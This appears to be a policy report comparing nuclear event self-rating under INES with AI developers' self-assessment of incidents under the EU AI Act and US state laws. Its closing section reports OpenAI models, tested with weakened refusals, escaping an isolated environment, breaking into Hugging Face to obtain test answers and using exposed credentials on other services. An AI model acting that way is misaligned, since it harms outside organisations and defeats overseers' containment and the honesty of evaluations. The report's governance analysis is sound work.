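# What nuclear event self-rating teaches about AI developers grading their own incidents

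## How nuclear events and AI incidents come to be graded by those responsible

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is a seven-level scale that governments use to tell the public how serious a nuclear or radiation event was. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency manage the scale, but each country rates the events on its own territory and chooses whether to share the result. Countries often start from a level that the plant's operator proposes. The party responsible for an event is therefore the first to judge its severity, which this report calls self-rating.

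Similarly, when an AI model causes harm or gets out of a test environment, its developer usually makes the first judgement of how serious the incident was. In the summer of 2026, agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked outside organisations. Both companies disclosed the breaches themselves, and in December the European Commission was still assessing their answers to its questions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Nuclear countries have graded their own events for more than three decades, so their experience may show what goes wrong with self-rating and what keeps raters honest.

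### What INES is for

Accidents at nuclear facilities in the 1980s drew international press attention, but governments had no common way to convey how severe each one was. France and Japan already had national scales. In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency convened experts to design an international scale, who drew on both national scales and used earthquake scales as a model (IAEA, *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual*, 2009). The first version covered only nuclear power plants. Later versions covered all civil nuclear installations, and then the transport and use of radioactive material anywhere, including lost sources found in scrap metal.

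| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | A single death from radiation |
| 3 | Serious incident | |
| 2 | Incident | |
| 1 | Anomaly | |
| 0 | Below scale: no safety significance | |

Each step up the scale means an event roughly ten times as severe. The designers wanted a wide gap between Chernobyl and anything milder, so Three Mile Island sits two levels below it. Besides harm, raters consider the state of a plant's radiation barriers and its defence in depth, the layers of protection that should keep a single failure from causing harm. A near miss, in which safeguards fail but no harm follows, can therefore reach Level 3. That level is called "serious incident", which is easily confused with the same term in the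 European Union's AI Act, where it means an event whose harm has reached a legal threshold.

INES is a tool for communication. The IAEA says it should not determine which events an operator must report to its regulator. It should not be used to manage emergencies either, because evacuation decisions depend on factors that a rating leaves out, such as the weather and the number of people nearby, and raters work in hindsight. The IAEA also warns against ranking countries or plants by their ratings, since countries differ in how they publicise minor events and serious ones are too rare for meaningful statistics.

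International sharing is voluntary too. The IAEA encourages states to post any event that is rated Level 2 or above or attracts international interest, within 24 hours if possible. The country's INES National Officer, an expert it appoints to oversee its ratings, posts the event. Almost 80 states have one, according to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*.

INES creates no duty to report, so nuclear countries put that duty in separate rules. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* (2014), a guide to setting up national arrangements, lists keeping reporting requirements independent of INES ratings as good practice, though some countries link the two. Where the requirements are independent, an operator who underrates an event must still report it to the regulator. AI law mostly ties reporting to severity, and the developer's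 own view of how serious an event was often determines whether it has to report.

### Two layers in nuclear power, often one in AI

In nuclear power, the operator usually proposes a rating and the state is responsible for the final one. In France, licensees report every significant event within 24 hours and propose an INES level, but the nuclear safety authority (ASN) takes full responsibility for the final level, according to its *Presentation and objectives*. Most events are minor. Of the 1,372 that ASN counted in 2022 across nuclear sites, medicine, industry and transport, 1,223 were rated Level 0, 148 Level 1 and one Level 2.

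In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not require plants to rate events on INES. The agency itself sends the IAEA a rating when an event reaches Level 2 or draws international interest, according to the NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*.

The IAEA's guide gives a practical reason for involving the operator. Rating an event in which nobody was hurt requires understanding the plant's safety systems and the technical case for believing the plant safe, and the operator's staff know these best. The guide concedes that the operator, "during an event, may not be the most trusted", and calls any national arrangement a compromise between knowledge and trust. The regulator's approval supplies some of the missing trust, but the state still has influence over ratings. The IAEA leaves it to each state to decide how to apply the scale, and a government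 may have a national industry and a reputation to protect.

AI developers often assess their own incidents alone. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, which covers AI systems in uses that the law classes as high-risk, the time limits for reporting a serious incident run from when the company (or in some cases its customer) becomes aware of it. The company also establishes whether its system caused the harm. An authority then receives the report and can act on it, but the article contains no step at which the company proposes a severity grade and the authority approves it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field has no standardised classification for AI incidents, so there is no common grade to propose.

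### Who receives reports about AI

In the EU, where a company reports a serious incident depends on the type of AI involved. Companies that supply high-risk systems report to national market surveillance authorities, which police product safety and notify the European Commission. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act (2024), companies that build general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable class, report to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. For the largest developers, the AI Office matters most at present because the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

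Two American states have their own rules, which Sidhu and colleagues describe. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act has adopted California's definition.

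The OECD, whose nuclear agency helped to create INES, has a smaller role in AI. It has published a definition of an AI incident and a common reporting framework. Its AI Incidents Monitor collects cases from reputable news media, so it covers incidents that are already public.

The EU's reports also have a different audience from INES ratings. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes them as an early warning system for the authorities and a way of holding companies accountable. Neither purpose requires telling the public, promptly and on a known scale, how serious an event was, which is INES's only purpose.

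All these recipients depend on the developer for information, because the developer holds the logs of what the user asked, what the model did, which permissions it had and which alarms went off. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), observe that developers can gather comprehensive data on their own systems, while outsiders cannot analyse an incident whose records stay inside the company. But Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe cases in which a company can see the dangerous event, such as a model helping someone with a weapon, but cannot see the harm, because it happens elsewhere. Automated monitoring also misses many incidents inside the company. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

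### Three safeguards

Nuclear power and other hazardous industries have found ways to limit the damage when a self-rating is wrong or missing. Three of these methods are candidates for use in AI.

*Independent confirmation* is a check of the rating by someone who neither caused the event nor answers to those who did. The French regulator's approval qualifies. The IAEA recommends that regulators agree to every rating, even at Levels 0 and 1, where an underrated event would otherwise attract no attention. It also recommends that operators give the job to staff outside operations, for example in quality assurance. This is sensible but isn't independent confirmation, because those staff still answer to the operator.

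A *mandatory floor* is a rule that sets a minimum rating, or a duty to report, once a stated fact holds, regardless of the rater's judgment. Under INES, an event in which radiation has killed one person cannot be rated below Level 4. In the United States, the NRC lists plant conditions that operators must report even if the event came nowhere near causing harm. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of a utility that notified the NRC in 2024 because a plant's secondary containment, an outer barrier against leaks, had not worked for eight hours.

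A *confidential channel* is a route for reporting events to a body that does not publish the reporter's identity or the full report. Confirmation cannot help if nobody mentions the event, and a floor works only if someone admits that the stated fact holds. A confidential channel is meant to encourage such disclosures by making them less risky. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to the standard example, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. INES is not a model for this kind of channel because its purpose is to inform the public about events.

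### Differences the comparison has to survive

Researchers have turned to nuclear power for ideas about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys work on topics including regulators, liability law and incident reporting. However, *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Vermeer's study of how governments have handled nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which found that each offered only partial lessons for AI. Four differences between nuclear power and AI bear directly on self-rating.

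A nuclear plant has a licence and an approved design, so when something fails, the rater can ask how far the plant has departed from that design. The IAEA says that INES measures the degradation of the approved design and does not assess whether the design was good enough. Someone rating an AI incident has much less to compare the system against, because developers modify their systems after release and the threats change quickly. A safeguard that depends on comparing the system with a fixed reference will need some substitute for the licence.

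Radiation is also easier to measure than most of what AI does to people. For large releases, INES raters convert the material released into an equivalent amount of the isotope iodine-131, so that very different leaks can be compared. AI harms have no such common unit. The EU's definition of a serious incident alone covers death, damaged infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. When Gomez and colleagues tested an escalation framework on ten AI incidents, two cases that regulators had clearly treated as severe did not reach the "severe" level in any category of harm. The harm was largely psychological distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity, for which the severity scale had no suitable description.

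This second contrast is weaker than it looks. According to the IAEA, the vast majority of nuclear and radiation events are failures of equipment or procedure, and many have no actual consequences. When there are none, raters have no dose or release to measure and must judge how much protection was left. An AI developer faces a similar question after a near miss, so AI developers may well learn more from the lower half of INES than from the famous accidents at the top.

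The NRC also stations resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, so an operator there rates an event knowing that a government employee may have seen it too. AI developers have no resident inspectors. The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026, but it uses them from a distance. Stanciuc reports that the Commission sent the two companies requests for information in October to find out more about the summer's breaches.

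Finally, INES covers only safety. The IAEA excludes military uses, security-related events and malicious acts. AI incidents are harder to sort into safety and security, because a criminal may misuse a model, or a model may break into a computer system without being told to. The 2026 breaches were containment failures for the developers and security incidents for the victims, so an AI scale with the same scope as INES might leave them out.

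## How a nuclear event is scored from 0 to 7

Under the 2008 edition of the IAEA's User's Manual, raters assess an event's effect on three things: people and the environment, the radiation barriers and controls inside the facility, and defence in depth. They assign a level for each, and the highest level is the event's rating.

One of the manual's worked examples, a reactor core melt that closely follows Three Mile Island, shows the effect of this rule. More than 10% of the fuel melted, but the containment held. Nobody outside the site could have received more than 0.8 millisieverts, less than most people get from natural sources in a year. (The millisievert measures radiation by the harm it is likely to do to a person.) The effect on people and the environment was far below an accident level. But the molten core was a Level 5 on barriers and controls, so the whole event was a Level 5.

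### Converting a release into iodine-131

For Levels 4 to 7, the accident levels, raters look first at how much radioactive material escaped. A rating based on the doses people received would make a severe accident look minor if a well-run evacuation had kept those doses low.

A damaged reactor releases many isotopes, and some are far more dangerous than others. Raters convert each one into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose, then add up the results:

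iodine-131 equivalent = (activity of isotope A × its multiplier) + (activity of isotope B × its multiplier) + …

Activity is measured in terabecquerels (TBq), or trillions of atomic decays per second. The multiplier is 1 for iodine-131, 20 for strontium-90, 40 for caesium-137 and 10,000 for plutonium-239. It is 0.02 for tritium, and noble gases count as zero.

To get these multipliers, the IAEA estimated the dose an adult would receive from breathing the passing cloud and from 50 years of exposure to the ground where the material settled. It left out contaminated food because it assumed the authorities would keep people from eating it. An isotope's multiplier is its total dose divided by the total for the same activity of iodine-131. About 94% of the dose from caesium-137 comes from the ground, because caesium stays there for decades, while iodine-131 is mostly gone within weeks.

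| Level | Release to the atmosphere, in TBq of iodine-131 equivalent | Suggested boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tens to hundreds | Up to about 500 |
| 5 | Hundreds to thousands | About 500 to 5,000 |
| 6 | Thousands to tens of thousands | About 5,000 to 50,000 |
| 7 | More than several tens of thousands | Above about 50,000 |

The wording in the middle column is deliberately vague because early estimates of a release are rough. The IAEA considered precise numbers inappropriate for the definitions, and it suggests the boundaries only to help countries rate events consistently.

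The manual's example of a fire in a plutonium production reactor, evidently the 1957 Windscale fire in Britain, illustrates the calculation. The fire released between 500 and 700 TBq of iodine-131 and between 20 and 40 TBq of caesium-137. The low estimate is 500 + (20 × 40) = 1,300 TBq, and the high estimate is 700 + (40 × 40) = 2,300 TBq. Caesium made up only about a twentieth of the activity but more than half of the total after conversion. Both estimates fall in Level 5 even though the high one is nearly double the low one, which is an advantage of such wide bands when information is poor.

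### Doses to individuals

When little or nothing has escaped into the air, raters look at the doses individuals received. The table gives the minimum level when one person is exposed and the higher levels that apply when more people are.

| Exposure | One person | More people |
|---|---|---|
| Death from radiation, or a dose likely to kill | 4 | 5 for several, 6 for a few tens |
| Non-fatal injury such as a radiation burn, or a dose likely to cause one | 3 | 4 for several, 5 for a few tens |
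| More than ten times a worker's annual legal limit | 3 | 4 for 10 or more, 5 for 100 or more |
| More than 10 millisieverts to a member of the public, or a worker over the annual legal limit | 2 | 3 for 10 or more, 4 for 100 or more |
| A member of the public over the annual legal limit, or a worker over a stricter national target | 1 | 2 for 10 or more, 3 for 100 or more |

The IAEA suggests reading "several" as more than three and "a few tens" as more than 30. In Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, scrap collectors took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine and broke open its caesium source, and four people died. For a broken source, raters compare the release with the amount that the IAEA considers dangerous if dispersed. The Goiânia source held about 2.5 times that amount, and Level 4 requires more than 250 times, so the release alone would have rated well below Level 4. The accident was rated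 Level 5 because four deaths count as "several". If three people had died, it would have been Level 4 under the suggested reading.

Some of these thresholds also depend on legal limits. A worker's annual limit is 20 millisieverts in one of the manual's examples and 50 in another, so a dose of 30 millisieverts would be Level 2 under the first limit but might not be under the second.

The scale's criteria have also changed. Under the IAEA's *The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) User's Manual* (2001), a release that gave the most exposed members of the public a few tenths of a millisievert was a Level 3. Under the 2008 edition, a dose to one member of the public must exceed 10 millisieverts to justify even Level 2 on its own. Comparing an old rating with a recent one therefore requires knowing which edition the raters used.

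### Damage that stays inside the facility

The criterion for barriers and controls applies only to large facilities, where the worst possible accident would reach at least Level 5. It exists because of cases like Three Mile Island. Without it, a core melt that stayed inside the containment would count only as a near miss and could score no higher than Level 3.

An event reaches Level 5 on the barriers criterion if more than a few per cent of a power reactor's fuel melts, and Level 4 if more than about 0.1% of the core's radioactive material escapes from the fuel. At one reactor described in the manual, inspectors expected to find a few failed fuel rods but found about 200 out of 3,400. Only about 0.06% of the core's material had leaked into the cooling water, so the event scored 0 on barriers, but it scored higher on defence in depth.

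Levels 2 and 3 cover large spills and high radiation in places where people work. A dose rate above 50 millisieverts an hour in an ordinary working area is Level 2, and one above 1,000 is Level 3, whether or not anyone was there.

Because nobody can look inside a damaged core to see how much has melted, the IAEA advises plants and their regulators to agree beforehand on measurable signs, such as the radioactivity of the cooling water, and to base the rating on them.

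### Scoring a near miss

Most events release nothing and injure nobody. For these, raters estimate how close the event came to an accident. At most facilities, and at shut-down power reactors, they do this by counting safety layers.

They start with the worst accident that could have happened if every relevant protection had failed. The IAEA wants them to consider anything physically possible, not just the scenarios in the plant's own safety case. Then they count the independent layers that were still working and read off a basic rating:

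| Safety layers left | Worst accident would be Level 5–7 | Worst accident would be Level 3–4 | Worst accident would be Level 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A near miss can be rated no higher than Level 3 because no accident took place. The cap is lower where the worst possible accident would be less severe. For example, a near miss at a small research reactor whose worst accident would be a Level 4 can reach only Level 2.

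A layer can be a machine, a barrier or a procedure, but it has to be reliable and independent of the others. As a rule of thumb, the IAEA expects a layer to fail about once in every hundred times it is needed. Two alarms that act through the same interlock count as one layer, while two pumps that can each do the whole job count as two, unless both depend on something with no backup, such as a single power supply. Raters may also treat time as a highly reliable layer. For example, if the water around the fuel would take days to heat up, staff have many ways to fix the problem.

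For running reactors, raters use a different method built on the same idea. They ask whether something happened that the safety systems had to deal with, how often the plant's designers expected it to happen, and how well the systems could have coped. Suppose a plant has four diesel generators in case it loses power from the grid. If one fails a routine test, the event is a Level 0. If staff discover that all four have been out of action for a month, the event would probably be a Level 3 even if the grid never failed, because grid failures are common enough that only luck kept the plant from needing the generators. An event is a Level 2 if the safety systems all work perfectly but have to deal with something the designers thought very unlikely, because defence in depth includes preventing such challenges.

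Once they have a basic rating, raters consider raising it by one level. There are three grounds for doing so:

- **Common-cause failure.** One fault disabled, or could have disabled, several protections at once.
- **Poor procedures.** Staff had wrong or inadequate instructions, for example, or routine checks missed a fault that they should have caught.
- **Poor safety culture.** Staff broke a rule without approval, for example, or the plant had not learned from an earlier event of the same kind.

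Raters can add at most one level, even if all three factors apply. They may not count a fault twice, and may go up to the cap only if one more failure would have caused an accident.

A 2006 event at the Forsmark plant in Sweden received such an increase. An electrical fault cut the plant off from the grid and sent a surge through its backup power supplies. Two of the four supplies tripped, so two of the four emergency diesel generators could not connect, and operators lost many of their instrument readings. They restored the connections by hand after about 20 minutes. In the manual's account, the basic rating could be Level 1 or Level 2, and the raters chose Level 1 because all the cooling systems would have worked once staff switched the power over. They then raised the rating to Level 2 because the same surge could easily have knocked out all four supplies.

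Counting safety layers doesn't require measuring radiation, so an AI developer could try something similar after an agent broke out of a test environment. It would be harder than at a power plant to show that the layers are independent. If a network block and an alarm rely on the same access controls, they count as one layer. Unlike plant equipment, a capable model may also look for ways around several protections in turn, and it is unclear how a developer would show that any one of them fails only once in a hundred attempts.

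### A cooling failure, from facts to final level

A reactor that is shut down still needs cooling, because its fuel keeps giving off heat as it decays. In another of the manual's examples, a reactor had been shut down for about 16 months when faulty maintenance cut the power to part of its protection system. Staff had already disconnected the alternative supply for separate maintenance. Valves in the cooling system closed automatically, leaving the reactor without cooling for about six hours. The water warmed by about 0.3°C an hour, less than 2°C in total.

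1. **Actual consequences.** Nothing escaped, nobody received a dose and the fuel was undamaged, so the event scores 0 on people and the environment and 0 on barriers and controls.
2. **Worst possible accident.** A shut-down power reactor still holds enough radioactive material for an accident at Levels 5 to 7, so the near miss could score as high as Level 3.
3. **Safety layers left.** The fuel was giving off so little heat that staff had a very long time to act. That time counts as a highly reliable layer, and the basic rating is 0.
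4. **Increase.** The maintenance had taken the reactor outside its authorised operating limits, which raises the rating by one.

The final rating is Level 1. The IAEA adds that if the fuel had been hotter, there would have been no long delay to rely on, and the only two layers would have been restoring the power and cooling the reactor in some other way. The basic rating would then have been Level 2. The increase would not have taken it to Level 3, because one more failure would still not have caused an accident.

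### Where raters have to use judgement

To the public, Level 0 means that an event had no significance for safety, but the IAEA admits that it is difficult to get countries to draw the line between Level 0 and Level 1 in exactly the same place. Most events are minor, so many of them fall near that line. The manual lists "0 or 1" for a transport package that has little or no damage, or has the wrong labels, and the rater chooses between them. In one example, a train carrying spent nuclear fuel derailed at 28 kilometres an hour. The wagons stayed upright, or nearly so, and no radiation escaped. The event could have been either level, and it was rated 0 because there was no sign of a poor safety culture.

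Counting layers leaves more room for disagreement, and the result matters more. Three of the manual's examples involve the same plant design after the reactor has been shut down. In each, rising pressure closes the valves in the cooling system, and operators have to reopen them. In the first, the steam generators can also remove heat, so there are four layers and the event is Level 0. In the second, the steam generators are open for repairs, but staff have at least five hours to act, so there are two layers and the event is Level 2. The third is the same as the second, except that the reactor has only just shut down, so staff have less time. There are still two sets of cooling equipment, but both depend on operators carrying out a fairly complex task quickly. The raters therefore count them as one layer and rate the event Level 3.

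Nobody was harmed in any of the three. An outsider could check the facts about the steam generators and the hours available. How far to trust the operators under pressure is a matter of opinion, and it accounts for much of the difference between Level 2 and Level 3. The operating company's staff know the most about this, but they are being asked to judge their own colleagues' reliability.

Safety culture raises the same problem more sharply. Some signs of a poor culture are easy to see, such as running a reactor outside its authorised limits. Others, such as "an accumulation of human errors", require raters to decide how many errors are too many. The IAEA wants them to judge this quickly, without a long investigation, and allows them to revise the judgement later. In one example, a diesel generator was out of service for six hours and staff skipped the tests of other safety equipment that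 the rules then required. The equipment was found to be working, but raters raised the rating from 0 to 1 because staff had broken the rules. In another, staff forgot to reopen four valves after a test, and a reactor ran for 18 days without the spray system that protects its containment. Raters also rated this Level 1. They attributed it to human error and added nothing for safety culture, since the basic rating already reflected the breach of operating limits.

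An operator rating its own plant has a reason to prefer "human error" to "poor safety culture", because blaming safety culture means criticizing its own management. A finding of poor safety culture raises the rating by only one level, but that can move a minor event from level 0, which has no safety significance, to level 1, which is officially an anomaly.

Raters also have to decide how many events there were. The Christian Science Monitor's *How can Fukushima crisis be rated as severe as Chernobyl?* reports that Japanese officials at first rated each stricken reactor at Fukushima separately. It also cites specialists who think the criteria are so vague that each country can interpret them in its own way. That seems too harsh for the accident levels, which have numerical boundaries, but it fairly describes much of what happens below them.

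### No level above 7

Level 7 starts at about 50,000 TBq and has no upper limit. The manual's calculation for an accident that is plainly Chernobyl comes to 5.4 million TBq, more than a hundred times that threshold. If the scale continued in the same tenfold steps, Level 8 would start at 500,000 TBq and Level 9 at 5 million, so Chernobyl would be just inside Level 9. Fukushima released far less but is also rated Level 7.

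In *Nuclear accidents*, the British scientist David Smythe argues that Fukushima proved INES "not fit for purpose". In 2011 he designed a replacement, the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale (NAMS), which measures the radiation released on a continuous scale with no top level. One argument for it is that INES mixes up magnitude, the size of an event at its source, with intensity, its effects in a particular place. Earthquake scientists keep the two separate.

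Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compared INES levels with NAMS scores and with each accident's dollar cost, and found that INES was inconsistent with both. For their INES levels to match their costs, Chernobyl and Fukushima would need to be rated between 10 and 11. Together the two accidents cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events in the data combined.

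The distribution of accident costs helps explain why it matters that INES stops at level 7. Among accidents since Three Mile Island, the chance that one costs more than *x* falls roughly in proportion to 1/*x*^α, with α between 0.5 and 0.6, so an accident ten times as expensive is only three to four times as rare. A few enormous accidents therefore account for most of the total cost, and INES puts them in a single level.

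Cost is a debatable measure of severity, however, and a level that doesn't track it is not necessarily wrong. In the preprint of the same study, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) count destroyed property, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, and add $6 million for each death. They defend dollars as a way to compare very different accidents, since the same release can do much more damage in one place than in another. But much of the cost depends on what a government decides to do afterwards. The IAEA leaves protective measures out of the rating because countries plan differently, and some evacuate people as a precaution when the release does not justify it.

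The mismatch between an accident's level and the radiation it released is harder to dismiss, because the IAEA defines Levels 4 to 7 partly by release. The highest-score rule explains some of the mismatch. Three Mile Island is a Level 5 because its core melted, but it would score very low on a scale that measured only the radiation released. The rule cannot explain why accidents of very different sizes share Level 7.

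The IAEA's manual predates these criticisms but partly answers them. According to the manual, INES is meant for quick communication, not for measuring an accident's total consequences or comparing plants and countries. Wheatley and colleagues would agree with at least some of this, since they chose not to base their own risk estimates on INES levels. The need for quick communication is also a good argument against a scale with decimal places, which would look far more exact than the first estimates of a release are. That argument is weaker once investigators have settled on a figure. The IAEA could then add higher levels, or publish the size of the release next to the rating, without slowing the first announcement.

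## How a developer decides whether an event is a serious incident under EU law

INES raters choose among eight levels. A developer applying the EU AI Act has only two answers available: either the event is a serious incident and the developer must report it, or it is not and the Act requires no report. To get there, the developer has to settle four questions:

1. Does the event involve a high-risk system or a model with systemic risk?
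2. Did it lead to one of the harms that the Act lists?
3. Did the AI cause that harm, directly or indirectly?
4. When did the developer become aware of it?

The developer itself decides, at least at first, whether an event is a serious incident. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an article written before the law took effect, raised the question of how companies could apply the threshold uniformly.

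### Which duty applies

A high-risk system serves a sensitive purpose named in the Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or acts as a safety component in a product such as a medical device. Its provider must report under Article 73. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and providers of models with systemic risk must report under Article 55(1)(c). A company that builds a recruitment tool on its own large model could have to file both kinds of report.

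The calculation threshold is easy to apply, but it may soon cover far more models than the handful it covered when the Act passed. Developers can show that they comply with the Act's rules for models by following the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules. Their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* cites estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years.

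Only the duty for models has much effect today. It began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 73 was due to follow a year later, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027.

The reporting duty that does apply, in Article 55, concerns AI *models*, but Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as something that happens to an AI *system*. The European Commission acknowledges this gap in its draft guidance and refers developers to Commitment 9 of the Code, which sets out what to report and when. A developer that has not signed the Code must still report "without undue delay", but the Act sets no fixed deadline.

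### The four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction is serious if it leads to any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Industry has criticised many of these terms as vague, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft in late September, took comments until 7 November, and appears not to have issued a final version. Some of the draft's lists of examples are unfinished, and it does not cover models with systemic risk, but it is the most detailed account of how the Commission interprets the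 four harms.

| Harm | What the draft would count |
|---|---|
| Health | A life-threatening illness or injury, an impairment of the body (even a temporary one), a stay in hospital, or a psychological illness that disrupts daily life |
| Infrastructure | A disruption that endangers lives or basic supplies, for example, and that is also irreversible, such as the permanent loss of patient records |
| Fundamental rights | A significant violation on a large scale, such as recruitment software that excludes candidates by ethnicity |
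| Property | Damage that leaves something unusable for its purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price |
| Environment | Contamination, or lasting or widespread damage to ecosystems |

The word "irreversible" excludes many disruptions. If an AI system blacked out a city for a day before engineers restored the power, the blackout would not count as an infrastructure incident unless it did some permanent damage, although a death during it would count as a health incident.

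Article 3(49) does not require a breach of fundamental rights to be serious, but the Commission's draft guidance reads that requirement into it so that authorities do not receive many reports that call for no action. A developer then has to decide what counts as a large scale. One unfairly rejected job applicant presumably would not count, but a pattern of such rejections might. The company will see that pattern only if it compares results across groups of applicants.

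The health category includes serious psychological illness, which was missing from the scale that Gomez and colleagues tested. Distress that leaves a person able to manage daily life would still not qualify.

Article 3(49) covers an event only if it leads to harm, whereas INES also covers near misses. Some EU reporting duties are broader. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, providers of essential services must report an incident that is merely capable of causing severe disruption, and must send an early warning within 24 hours.

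Where another EU law, such as NIS2, already requires equivalent reports, Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report only breaches of fundamental rights. By the draft's reasoning, this limit covers providers of AI systems that help run electricity or water networks, so the infrastructure category may rarely matter for the systems most likely to disrupt infrastructure.

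### Whether the AI caused the harm

Under the draft's "but for" test, the AI caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without the incident or malfunction. A reasonable likelihood of this causal link is enough.

Indirect causes count too. If a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on the result to choose the wrong treatment, the system indirectly caused any harm to the patient.

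The Commission would limit the duty to report to systems that people use for their intended purpose or misuse in a reasonably foreseeable way. The provider would not have to report harm that came from an unexpected error by the user. This limit would give the provider some room to blame the user and would be hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no single intended purpose. Commitment 9 of the Code has no such limit for models. It is enough that the model's involvement led to the harm, directly or indirectly.

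### Deadlines, and when they start

| Type of incident | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Systemic-risk models (Commitment 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that also harms people's collective interests across several EU countries ("widespread infringement") | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
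| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately once it has established that its system caused, or probably caused, the incident. The final deadline for reporting runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident, so it cannot gain time by prolonging its investigation into the cause.

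The Code's deadlines start later, when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If a developer has read about a cyberattack in the news but doesn't know that its own model carried it out, no deadline has started. To discourage developers from ignoring incidents, the Code has them review police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and tell users and other outsiders how to report incidents to them, but a developer that still doesn't notice its model's involvement faces no deadline.

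The two regimes also differ in what follows the first report. The provider of a high-risk system may send an incomplete report at first and has no fixed deadline for completing it. It must investigate the incident, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

A developer following the Code updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. An incident is resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm where possible and to deal with the underlying risk. The developer judges when it has done enough, and a slow repair postpones the final report. The developer must keep its records for at least five years.

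### What the developer tells the Commission

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for incidents involving systemic-risk models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). It follows the list of information in Commitment 9. The first report has to give the following, as far as the developer knows:

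- when the incident began and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- which model was involved
- what material shows the model's part in the incident
- what the developer has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The developer can later add an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns it has found, including data on near misses. The form has no other place for near misses, and a developer fills it in only if a serious incident has also happened.

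The Commission learns what the harm was, but the form has no field for a severity grade, so the developer does not have to say how bad it thinks the incident is compared with others. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, points out a smaller omission, the lack of a clear field for whether a report is the first, an update or the last.

Under the Code, reporting an incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing", and the law firm act legal attributes the same position to the Commission. The firm compares this to the EU's rules on data breaches, under which notifying the authorities does not automatically lead to a penalty, but it is unsure whether the principle will hold in practice. The facts in a report could still reveal a breach of the law, such as the developer's failure to do a required risk assessment.

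### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities in an environment meant to be isolated, and had weakened their usual refusals for the test. The models reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it the week before OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed login details to get into accounts on four other services.

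Article 73 does not apply because OpenAI was not supplying a system for recruitment, medicine or any other high-risk use, and the article has no practical effect yet. The relevant duty is in Article 55, which covers the company's most capable models.

Of the categories of harm, the event best fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which explicitly includes cyberattacks. OpenAI itself called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", so it could hardly argue that the breach was minor. Its account mentions no injury and no irreversible damage to infrastructure. The property category fits poorly because the draft's test is whether damage has made something unusable, and an attacker can break into a system without damaging it.

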